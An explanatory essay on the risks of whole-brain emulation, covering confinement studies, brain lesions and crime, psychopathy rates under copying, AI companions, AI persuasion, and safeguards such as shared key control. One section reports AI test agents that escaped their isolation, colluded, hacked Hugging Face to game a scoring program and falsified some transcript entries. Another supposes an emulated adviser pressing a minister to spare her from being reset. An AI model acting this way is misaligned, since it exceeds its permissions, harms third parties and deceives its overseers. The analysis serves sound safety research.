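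A short test might not reveal the problems that isolation causes. Before the main mission, another crew spent 105 days in the same facility. According to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, their stress levels and sleep patterns did not change. In the longer mission, average depression scores rose only after day 260. A laboratory that tested an emulation for three months might conclude too early that it could tolerate confinement.

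Running an emulation faster would make this worse. At five times human speed, it would live through 520 days in 104. Its visitors would seem to speak at a fifth of their normal pace, and a weekly call from its sister would seem to come every five weeks. The Mars-500 organisers imposed something similar for most of the mission by delaying messages, as the distance from Earth would. The experiment couldn't show how much of the men's frustration with mission control came from those delays.

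Space agencies also study people who spend the winter at Antarctic bases, where they face monotony, danger, limited supplies and an abnormal cycle of light and dark. These stays usually last a year or less, and the groups may not resemble a space crew. Basner and colleagues cite a NASA review's conclusion that behavioural and psychiatric problems become more likely as a mission gets longer.

Solitary confinement in prison might be the closest comparison for a single emulation with no companions and no way to leave. But prisons may isolate people because they are already violent or mentally ill, so a higher rate of disturbance among prisoners in solitary wouldn't alone show that isolation caused it. An emulation could also have better company than a prisoner, if its owner allowed it. Another copy of the same person would be a poor substitute for friends, because it would have the same memories.

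### Changes of character after brain damage

A faulty emulation would be a person with an altered brain, and neurologists have described many such people. The most famous is Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod piercing the front of his brain in 1848. Afterwards he became childish, impulsive and unreliable, according to *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease*. A reconstruction in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* suggests that the rod also cut connections to regions far from the wound, including a bundle of fibres that links the underside of the frontal lobe to the front of the temporal lobe.

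Charles Whitman's case is more frightening but much less clear. In 1966 he killed 16 people. He had left a note in which he asked for an autopsy to find a physical cause for his violent urges. Doctors found a small tumour pressing on his amygdala, a region that helps regulate fear and aggression. But according to *Forensic neuropathology*, most of the experts involved stressed that nobody could establish a link between the tumour and the killings.

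Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature for cases with a clearer order of events. They found 17 people whose criminal behaviour was linked in time to a brain lesion (a local area of damage). Fifteen had no record of crime before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after doctors treated it. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes, such as assault, rape or murder.

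No single region was damaged in all 17 people, so Darby and colleagues used lesion network mapping. In brain scans of healthy people at rest, they looked for regions whose activity rose and fell with activity at each lesion site. All 17 sites were connected in this way to the same network, which overlapped with regions that are active when people make moral decisions, judge what things are worth and work out what others are thinking. A second group of 23 offenders, whose lesions might not have come before their crimes, gave nearly the same result.

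That technique is now in dispute. VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026) reports, from an analysis of more than 200 studies, that lesion network mapping tends to produce the same general network whatever the condition, even from randomly generated damage. In Askham's *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (2026), Shan Siddiqi and Darby's co-author Michael Fox defend the method. They say that proper studies compare the lesions with those that cause other conditions, and that the results then differ between conditions. Darby and colleagues made such a comparison, using 63 lesions that cause four other syndromes. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, thinks the truth lies between the two positions.

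*The origins of evil* analyzed the same 17 lesions with a different method, using data on which brain regions are active together while people perform tasks. It found only a weak overlap between the maps for different lesions, so there may be no single "crime network" for an emulation's builders to check. But the dispute is about which network the lesions affected, and it doesn't change the fact that 15 people with no known criminal record started committing crimes after their brains were damaged.

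### How often character survives, and whether planning does

Those 17 cases can't show how often brain damage leads to crime, because Darby and colleagues looked only for people who had offended. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said doctors tend to publish a case only if they find a link, so many patients with similar lesions and no criminal behaviour go unreported. According to the Harvard Gazette (2017), Darby's team stressed that not everyone with a lesion in the network commits crimes, and that genes, surroundings and social life probably matter too.

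Many people with brain injuries keep their character. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury* that even damage to the frontal lobes doesn't make everyone aggressive. The highest crime rate that Darby and colleagues cite is for frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys the front and sides of the brain. Up to 57% of patients have committed a crime, so at least 43% haven't, despite severe and worsening damage in the regions that seem to matter most.

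The evidence is mixed on whether people can lose their concern for others and still plan. The network that Darby and colleagues found did not include the regions most involved in cognitive control, which people use to resist impulses and keep to a plan. Some of their patients committed fraud or theft rather than violent crimes. These findings suggest that moral judgement can fail while much of the ability to plan survives.

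Miller and colleagues studied 61 people who became aggressive or irritable after a brain lesion, and reached a different conclusion. They divided the lesions into two groups, one linked to problems with motivation and the other to a loss of inhibition. In both, the lesions were connected to networks for cognitive control as well as for emotion. If that is right, many people who become aggressive after brain damage would be bad at conspiring. But this study used the same disputed technique as the earlier one, and 29 of its cases also appeared in the earlier one, so it doesn't independently test or clearly contradict those findings.

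A disinhibited emulation could also be dangerous even if it couldn't plan. If it controlled a hospital's drug supply, a single command given in anger might harm patients.

### How small an error could change someone

A mistake in the update rules would be more like a small chemical change throughout the brain than like a lesion, as the earlier comparison with drugs and sleep loss suggested.

The crewman with insomnia in Mars-500 shows how such a change might build up. He lost some sleep night after night, and tiredness and lapses of attention became routine. He was also one of two men who accounted for most of the conflicts. Basner and colleagues couldn't tell whether poor sleep made him quarrelsome or quarrels kept him awake. An emulation whose sleep was slightly wrong might have the same trouble, and its builders might blame its personality.

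Yet people who take antidepressants or sleep badly usually remain recognisably themselves. They may be duller, more irritable or more forgetful, but few become cruel. A small, widespread error is therefore more likely to make an emulation do its job badly or feel unwell. A dangerous change of character would probably require an error that mainly affected the circuits behind social feeling or self-restraint. An error's location may matter more than its size, since some people keep their character after losing a large piece of brain, while Gage's character changed greatly after a rod went through his frontal lobes.

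Engineers can't use human studies to set an error tolerance, such as a maximum percentage error in how fast synapses strengthen, because doctors can't give a patient a precise error in one learning rule and watch what happens for a year. Researchers could do this with an emulation by running two copies from the same state, one with an error added. That would be much better evidence than any lesion study, but it would mean deliberately damaging somebody's mind.

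Such damage may sometimes be reversible. Two of Darby's 17 patients stopped offending after doctors treated their lesions. Builders who found an error in an emulation might likewise be able to correct it and restore the original person's character, although the emulation would still remember what she had done and how people had reacted.

### How common are dangerous personalities?

Even a perfect copy could be dangerous if the original person was. One measurable source of danger is psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves a lack of remorse and empathy, often together with charm, deceit and impulsive behaviour. Fanatics and vengeful people can also be dangerous without being psychopaths.

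*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults. It estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy, but the figure depended heavily on the test used. The usual standard is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, in which a trained assessor scores 20 items based on an interview and records of the person's life. A score of at least 30 out of 40 normally counts as psychopathy. With this checklist or one of its versions, the estimate was 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.7%). With other tests, mostly self-report questionnaires, the estimate was 5.4%.

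The estimate also differed by group. It was 1.9% in ordinary communities and 12.9% among people from particular organisations, who included managers, buyers and advertising staff. The higher figure comes from only three studies of 668 people in total, most of whom did not take the standard checklist. If it is even partly right, a company that emulated one of its own executives might run a higher risk than one that emulated a randomly chosen member of the public.

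A diagnosis also doesn't mean that someone will do terrible things. Sanz-García and colleagues describe people with high levels of psychopathy who have never been violent or broken the law. But *White Matter Correlates of Psychopathic Traits in a Japanese Community Sample* notes that people with psychopathy commit a disproportionate number of crimes. The 1.2% is best treated as a rough example of how common one dangerous kind of personality might be.

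### A million people and a million copies

Suppose a country employs a million emulations, each made from a different, randomly chosen person. At a rate of 1.2%, about 12,000 would have psychopathy, and the number would almost always fall between 11,700 and 12,300. The country could deal with this predictable problem much as it deals with crime now, with police, audits and colleagues who report one another.

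Now suppose all million are copies of one randomly chosen person. There is a 98.8% chance that none of them has psychopathy and a 1.2% chance that they all do, including the police and auditors. The average is still 12,000, but copying has turned a small, steady risk into an all-or-nothing one.

Using a few different people changes the odds considerably. If m people are each copied equally often, the chance that none of them has psychopathy is 0.988^m.

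| Number of originals | Copies of each | Chance of no psychopathy at all | Chance that most emulations have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | about 333,000 | 96.4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 88.6% | less than one in a billion |
| 50 | 20,000 | 54.7% | practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | practically zero | practically zero |

With three originals instead of one, the chance that most of the emulations have psychopathy falls from 1.2% to about 0.04%. But the chance that at least some do rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, and with 50 originals it is 45%. A single original would therefore be safer if one bad emulation could release a deadly virus, but several would be much safer if a coup would require most of the army.

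These figures assume that copies of one person are all alike. That is reasonable for a lasting trait such as psychopathy, but less so for a breakdown, which depends partly on what each copy goes through. Let ρ measure how closely the failures go together, from 0 for unrelated people to 1 for copies that all fail or all stay well. For n emulations, each with probability p of failing, the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from the average number of failures, is:

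√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

With n at a million and p at 1.2%, the average is 12,000 whatever the value of ρ. The standard deviation is about 109 if ρ is 0, 34,000 if ρ is only 0.1, and 109,000 if ρ is 1. A bad year could therefore be far worse than the average suggests even if the copies' reactions were far from identical.

The Mars-500 crew is a less dramatic example. If a company had copied one of the six men at random to staff an isolated data centre, it would have had a one-in-three chance of copying a man untroubled by confinement and a one-in-six chance of copying the man who had symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks. In a mixed staff, the untroubled ones could have covered for the others.

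Copying does make one safety measure easier, because assessors could screen a million copies for psychopathy by interviewing one person and checking her records. They could spend years on this, which would be impractical for a million different people. The 1.2% applies to someone picked at random, so careful selection of the original person should reduce the risk. But if the assessors missed psychopathy in her, every copy would have it.

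## Observations of AI companions and AI agents in use

AI systems already in use provide some evidence of how the public would treat a mind that runs on a company's computers, and of how such a mind might escape the company's control. Studies of people can't show either. Millions of people confide in AI companions, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or lover. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have broken into computers without permission. Unlike an emulation, these systems learned from huge amounts of text and have no childhood, body or relatives.

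### Do AI companions make people less lonely?

A short conversation with an AI companion seems to reduce loneliness for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion or another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 0.25 standard deviations with the AI and 0.24 with the human. YouTube made no clear difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The team excluded about half of the 601 participants, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but the results held when it included them.

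In another of the team's experiments, 314 people chatted with an AI companion every day for a week. Each chat lowered their loneliness by about 6 points out of 100, but most of the relief was gone by the next day. Over the week, their loneliness scores fell by about one point a day, and scores fell at least as fast in a comparison group that only filled in the survey.

This may explain why a longer trial found no benefit for loneliness. In the trial, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. The chatbot eased bad moods, but only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than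 Talking to a Chatbot*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the student pairs had met briefly face to face and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may have favoured the humans.

Taking a break from AI may also reduce loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People who took the longer break also met others in person more often, though their general mood didn't change. About 26% of the one-day group dropped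 out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but the results were similar after the team adjusted for this.

Most of these people had been using ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. An emulated colleague could similarly isolate people even if no one became attached to her, because people who took every question to her would have less reason to talk to one another.

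### Heavy use and dependence

The effect of heavy use is harder to test. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine kinds of daily conversation with ChatGPT. Each kind paired text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

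For the same amount of use, people who talked to either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. These effects were all small, with regression coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end (a coefficient of 0.03), more dependent on it (0.10) and less sociable (−0.05). But participants were only given a minimum of five minutes a day, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. The average participant talked for just over five minutes a day, which is too little to amount to much of a friendship.

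Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which the study measured with a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling disconnected.

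Surveys of heavy companion users are more worrying. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The links were modest, with standardised coefficients of about −0.15 between chatbot use and time with people. The study measured both in the same survey, so it can't show whether chatbot use reduced time with people or whether people who already had less company turned to chatbots. An earlier study from the same laboratory, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), found lower well-being among users who had few social contacts and sought emotional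 support from companions.

Some users are in serious distress. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups. In interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup, so some of the distress may have begun before they used the app. Fang and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide.

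### Why an emulated friend might be different

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, told UBC News that people get a lot from a chatbot but "never have the chance to give something back". Epley, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks a chatbot can't provide the sense of being known by another person.

An accurate emulation of a man's sister might not have either problem, because she would know him and would need company herself, so he could do something for her in return. She might relieve his loneliness in a way that current companions don't.

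An emulated companion would also be harder to leave than a chatbot. Fang and colleagues cite research that found people who became emotionally dependent on Replika often believed it had needs and emotions they had to look after. With an emulation, that belief might be correct. A man who stopped visiting his emulated sister might be leaving her alone in a simulated room, and the company that ran her could remind him of this when her hosting contract was due for renewal.

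### Persuasion by a trusted partner

An emulated adviser might get her way by being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared how well AI and human experts persuade people. In three of its four experiments, a persuader argued for a British policy in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far people moved towards the policy compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

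| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and were asked to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

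The AI's main advantage was how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. People were also very bad at noticing false claims, and their impression that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

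An emulation running at normal speed would probably be no more persuasive than the original person. An emulated debater running at five times human speed could write about 270 words in 95 seconds, nearly as many as the AI put in one message. She would still need enough facts for a message of that length, so speed alone might not make her as persuasive as the AI.

When the team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm, but a minister might talk to an emulated adviser every day. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

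They also tested only strangers, and note that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust. Suppose an emulated adviser had known the minister for 20 years and wanted something for herself, such as a second copy of herself or a promise that nobody would reset her. She could argue for it using the trust she had earned by giving good advice about epidemics. The minister could limit her to short messages at human speed, but would then lose much of the benefit of a fast adviser.

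The AI in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their AI will argue for. An emulated person could refuse to defend something she thinks is wrong, so her owner would have less control, at least until the owner edited out her objections.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the break-in for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company gave them more than a thousand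 transcripts of the agents' actions. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but they say that the report discloses any important removals.

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents discovered that they could exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

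Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how an automatic scoring program worked, so they could trick it into passing them. There was no sign that hatred of Hugging Face or of people drove the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help other agents.

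Some of the agents' behavior resembles that of Shulman's superorganisms. Agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent directed hundreds of others, although the group also duplicated work and had conflicts. The incident supports Shulman's suggestion that software not copied from a brain could form self-sacrificing groups. It is much weaker evidence about emulations, because they would be copied from human brains and few people would sacrifice themselves to help a stranger pass a test.

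Early emulations also couldn't form such a large group, because by the earlier estimates, 1,200 of them would need 60% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026. But even a single emulation with a network connection could attack outside computers from its own data centre.

Its owner might also have more trouble finding out why it did so. Wijk and colleagues worked out the agents' motives largely by reading the reasoning the agents had written down. An emulation would have no reason to write down its thoughts, and nobody can yet read a plan from a recording of neurons. Records of its actions might not be reliable either. In about 7% of the agent transcripts that the investigators checked, the agents had falsified some entries, all on a small scale, to fool the scoring program.

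### What carries over to an emulation

People would probably become attached to emulations at least as easily as they do to chatbots, and owners would have a financial reason to encourage that attachment. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues made three chatbots by giving the same language model three sets of instructions, then had 1,381 people each talk to one of them for 15 minutes.

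| What the chatbot was told to be | Change in loneliness, out of 100 | How far people felt heard, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A caring companion | −8.7 | 71 |
| A formal assistant | −2.1 | 25 |
| An assistant for arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar only | +0.5 (not significant) | 12 |

A company can therefore make people feel much closer to the same model just by rewriting its instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled a model's relationship-seeking behavior more finely by changing its internal activity. They tested different settings over 20 daily sessions.

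Companion apps usually offer basic conversations for free and charge for more. Replika has advertised that its chatbot "genuinely cares about you", though De Freitas and colleagues say that such systems can't feel concern. Design can also keep people talking longer. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot when it used an expressive voice and 4.4 minutes when it used text.

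Nobody would have trained an emulated person to keep customers talking, and she might get bored with them. But her owner could choose an unusually charming person to emulate, or start every conversation from a saved state in which she was patient and well rested. Because the hardware would be expensive, the first customers would probably be governments or very rich families, and the owner would have a strong reason to make those families feel they couldn't stop paying.

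The agents' motives are a poor guide to an emulation's. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for a test score, presumably because developers had rewarded them for high scores in training. An emulated person might cheat on a test too, but she would probably care more about her reputation, her family or getting out of the data centre. Those motives are easier for people to understand. They also give her reasons for revenge, though the agents did harm without any.

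Weak isolation is more directly relevant, because the fault was in the computer systems around the agents and didn't depend on what kind of mind was using them. OpenAI meant to separate the agents but didn't close every route between them. A company could make the same mistake with an emulation, which might have years to look for a way out.

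## Safeguards and laws

A company needs a secure data centre only once it has an emulation to put in it. Well before that, it has to decide whether to make an emulation, practise on animals and choose somebody to scan.

### Whether to proceed at all

Not making human emulations is the only safeguard that would prevent every harm they could do or suffer. Bradley and Saad suggest a worldwide moratorium on emulations and deep learning systems more advanced than today's leading models, at least until people have a plan for making such systems safe without mistreating them. They admit this may be unrealistic. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a similar ban on research that risks creating artificial consciousness.

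It is hard to decide what such a ban should cover. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, notes that a ban on work with a clear path to artificial feeling would include neuron-by-neuron emulations of insects or mice but miss the language models that have caused public debate. Adding language models would extend the ban to almost the whole AI industry. The narrow ban would be enough if emulation were the only concern. Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems, so companies wouldn't lose much. Scientists would lose more, because they could alter an emulated brain more precisely than a living one, and emulations might eventually replace some animal experiments.

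80,000 Hours thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable to people who are pessimistic about other AI, if it makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. Other AI now looks likely to arrive long before emulation, so this reason for hurrying is much weaker than it was.

Banning all the underlying neuroscience would hold back medicine. Governments could instead ban only the last steps, which are scanning a whole human brain for emulation and running the result. But the computing overhang would keep growing during such a ban.

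### Animals first

A team that goes ahead can find many of its mistakes by emulating animals before people. A successful worm or mouse emulation would also give everyone else warning that human emulation was getting closer. Apart from the $100 million to $1 billion a mouse programme would cost, the main drawback is the harm to the animals. Inverse questions whether experiments on live animals are worth it when they may well lead to nothing.

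The emulated animals might suffer too. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which people should judge what they do to an emulated animal as they would judge doing it to the real one. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching its emulation's simulated tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so they should assume an emulated animal may feel as much as the original. He suggests giving it virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the model.

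Painkillers would make some tests less informative, because a mouse that feels no pain won't learn to avoid a hot plate as the original did. A laboratory could leave pain out of most runs and include it only in a few short ones that an ethics panel had approved.

Birch offers a way to decide which emulations need this care. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can feel things such as pain or pleasure, and is detailed enough to guide precautions. Insects, fish and mice are candidates, and he thinks a complete emulation of one that behaves like the original must be a candidate too. A roundworm is only an "investigation priority", meaning more research might make it a candidate, so its emulation would start in the same category. Today's fly models reproduce only a few of a fly's behaviours and fall well short of the complete emulation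 Birch describes.

He worries that people will dismiss the feelings of an emulated mouse because it can't talk, and then experiment on it without limit. The 20,000 chips that would hold one emulated person have 1.6 petabytes of memory, enough for 800 to 1,600 emulated mice, and a laboratory could restart all the mice every hour.

The principle of analogy also gives little protection where real animals have little. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed giving AI that may be conscious the same legal protection as other beings that can feel. Birch objects that this would amount to no protection where the law doesn't protect laboratory rats. In the United States, the main federal law on laboratory animals excludes rats and mice bred for research. Birch would raise the standard for both animals and AI.

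Even if a perfectly emulated mouse learned mazes normally for a year, that wouldn't answer the most important questions about an emulated person, such as whether she would keep her promises.

### Choosing the first person

An unnoticed flaw in the first person emulated would be in all of her copies, so choosing her deserves years of work. Her main job would be to help people find out whether emulation works. A retired nurse with a large family might therefore be a better choice than a brilliant physicist. Her relatives would notice if she changed, and thieves would have less use for a copy of her. She should also have a record of coping with monotony and of using authority well when others could check her.

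The head of the project, a politician or a major investor would be a poor choice for the first person to be emulated, because the first emulation shouldn't already have power over the people who test it. Eagerness may also be a bad sign. Some of the keenest volunteers will want to live forever or be copied a million times, and assessors should ask why.

Screening candidates for brain simulation would reduce the risk but couldn't eliminate it. If 1.2% of candidates have psychopathy, and assessors miss one case in ten while wrongly rejecting 5% of everyone else, a candidate who passes still has about a 0.13% chance of having it. Assessors also have no comparable checklist for predicting how someone would react to waking up in a computer.

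The scan destroys the brain, so Live Science compares making an emulation to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A volunteer who is dying would give up less, and the team could preserve her brain after a natural death. But her illness or its treatment might have altered her brain, and any delay after death could damage it further. If several people qualified, a team might reasonably prefer one whose illness hadn't affected the brain, even if someone else had better test results.

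The person being scanned can't give fully informed consent, because nobody can tell her what being an emulation is like. She can still decide many practical questions in advance, such as whether the team may copy her, how long it may keep her isolated, and what it should do if she wakes up confused and in distress. She should be able to withdraw at any time before the scan without giving a reason.

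The original person's consent might not cover the emulation. If the emulation is a new person with the same memories, somebody else consented on her behalf. The team should therefore ask the emulation for her own consent as soon as she can understand the question, and let her say no.

A failed attempt at brain emulation would also create obligations. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of", and that researchers might not be entitled to switch them off. Since running a damaged emulation costs far more than storing it, a team would be tempted to pause it, promise to repair it later, and never do so. The promise would be more believable if money were set aside before the scan and controlled by someone outside the team.

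### Testing fidelity over years

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) recommends testing emulations at two levels. Some tests compare the emulation's activity with a real brain's, including how often neurons fire, how closely they fire together and how they respond to a stimulus. Others compare the emulation's abilities with the original person's. These might include remembering a sequence of letters, changing strategy when the rules of a card game change, recognising what other people think, and recalling private memories.

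A good result is a match, even if it's a low score. Someone with dyslexia should still have it as an emulation.

No standard set of tests exists, and Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive one as necessary but not sufficient. Choosing the pass mark is also difficult. Suppose the volunteer takes 40 tests every year for five years before the scan, so that the team knows how much her scores normally vary. If each test has an independent 5% chance of failing a perfect copy through bad luck, the chance that a perfect copy passes all 40 is:

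0.95^40 ≈ 13%.

Allowing up to five failures raises this to about 99%. But an emulation that has lost only its concern for other people might fail just two or three tests, so it would also pass. The team should therefore judge the tests of social feeling and self-restraint separately, because a good memory can't make up for a lack of sympathy.

Becoming an emulation would probably change anyone's needs and goals, so Linssen and Koene see a case for running the first tests immediately afterwards, when any differences are more likely to come from the model. Errors in the slow update rules would appear only later. Repeated tests can detect the changes these errors cause, but may not distinguish them from an ordinary reaction to a strange new life.

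Running a second copy on a more precise version of the model could help show whether a simulation error is causing depression, though it would also put a second person through the test. For example, if a simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons may fire together more than they should. If the copy with smaller steps stayed well while the other became depressed, the step size would be a likely cause. If both became depressed, they might share a faulty update rule or simply be unhappy.

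At five times human speed, each year of the emulation's life would cost around $70 million. That is far less than the cost of the scan, but the owner would also have to leave her idle during testing while competitors put theirs to work. An outside body should decide when testing is over, because an owner who has spent billions will want it to be finished.

### Limits on speed, copies and editing

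Running an emulation at normal human speed would give people time to check her advice before acting on it and make it easier for her to talk to her family. But she would be slower to help in an emergency such as an epidemic. A government could allow short periods of higher speed with her agreement, though every emergency would create pressure to extend them.

Limits on copies of a simulated mind address the risk of coups and of flaws that all the copies share. A regulator could require a separate licence for each copy and limit how many senior posts in an army or ministry are held by copies of one person. As long as each copy needs 20,000 chips, inspectors can find unlicensed copies by checking large data centres. This method will stop working if engineers learn to run a mind on 15 chips.

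An emulation should also wait before making any permanent change to her own mind, and get agreement from a doctor and perhaps from an earlier saved version of herself. Bradley and Saad count restricting a person's abilities as a possible wrong, but biological people can't rewrite their own brains, so asking an emulated person to wait leaves her no worse off in this respect than she was before the scan. Removing her ambition to make her easier to manage would be much harder to justify.

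### Secure hosting and shared control

An emulation needs protection from outsiders, who may also need protection from her. That means separating her computers from other networks, keeping a record of everyone who has access, and having an independent group look for weaknesses before she starts and regularly afterwards. Isolation would make her lonelier and less useful as a researcher, since she couldn't use the internet or call a colleague.

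Linssen and Koene imagine criminals who infect a hosting company's computers and torture an emulated person until somebody pays a ransom. They doubt anyone can ever make such computers completely secure, because attackers keep improving too. Backups would help the victim recover, but each backup is another copy that criminals could steal.

They also warn that a model made for one company's specialised hardware might not run anywhere else. Its owner could then treat the emulated person badly without worrying that she'd leave. Requiring models to support a common format would make moving possible, but it would also make stolen copies easier to run.

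Someone also has to control the hardware. Linssen and Koene suggest that the emulated person own it, just as people own their bodies. This would protect her from an abusive company. But an early emulation couldn't afford the equipment, and if she had sole control, nobody could stop her when something went wrong.

Shared control might work better. Suppose that she owns the hardware through a trust, and five people hold keys to it: one from the company, one she chooses, a judge, a doctor and a foreign inspector. Anyone who wants to copy her, edit her mind or delete a backup needs three keys. If each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse her, the chance that at least three are willing is:

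(10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2) + (5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9) + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.9%.

Waiting for three keyholders to agree could be dangerous in an emergency, so any one of the five should be able to pause her. But there is a 41% chance that at least one of them would abuse that power, so a single key should pause her only for, say, a day, unless two other keyholders agree to extend the pause.

The calculation fails if the keyholders aren't independent. Five people who all owe their jobs to one government may all make the same decision. Shared control also doesn't restrict a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

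### A right to stop or pause

An emulated person in distress could ask her host to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which Linssen and Koene compare to euthanasia. They expect hosts to disagree about whether to allow it. Without a legal right to end the simulation, she might depend on the moral views of a company that loses money if it ends.

People could stop a dangerous emulation by pausing her, which is less drastic than killing her. Sandberg points out that emulations can have partial deaths, in which someone restores a destroyed emulation from a backup and she loses only the memories formed since the backup was made. A paused emulation needn't lose even those. Pausing would still harm her, because her family would go on ageing in the meantime and she'd have to trust other people to start her again.

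If she asked to be stopped permanently, a waiting period and an independent doctor would help to distinguish a settled decision from temporary distress or an error in the model. Her owner could edit out the wish before anyone else heard about it, so the person she chose as a keyholder should be able to talk to her alone. She could also never be sure that every copy of her was gone.

### Emma: safety measures that wrong an emulation

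Many of these safeguards restrict the emulation as well as its owner. Bradley and Saad examine this conflict in a thought experiment about Emma, a composite emulation, and OpenMind, the company that makes her. Once Emma can think clearly, OpenMind tests and reshapes her for about ten million subjective years, which takes just under two years on its computers. It then tests groups of her copies for another ten billion subjective years before releasing her.

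| What OpenMind does | How this is meant to help | How it may wrong Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her believe she has escaped | Shows how she'd behave if she were free | Deception |
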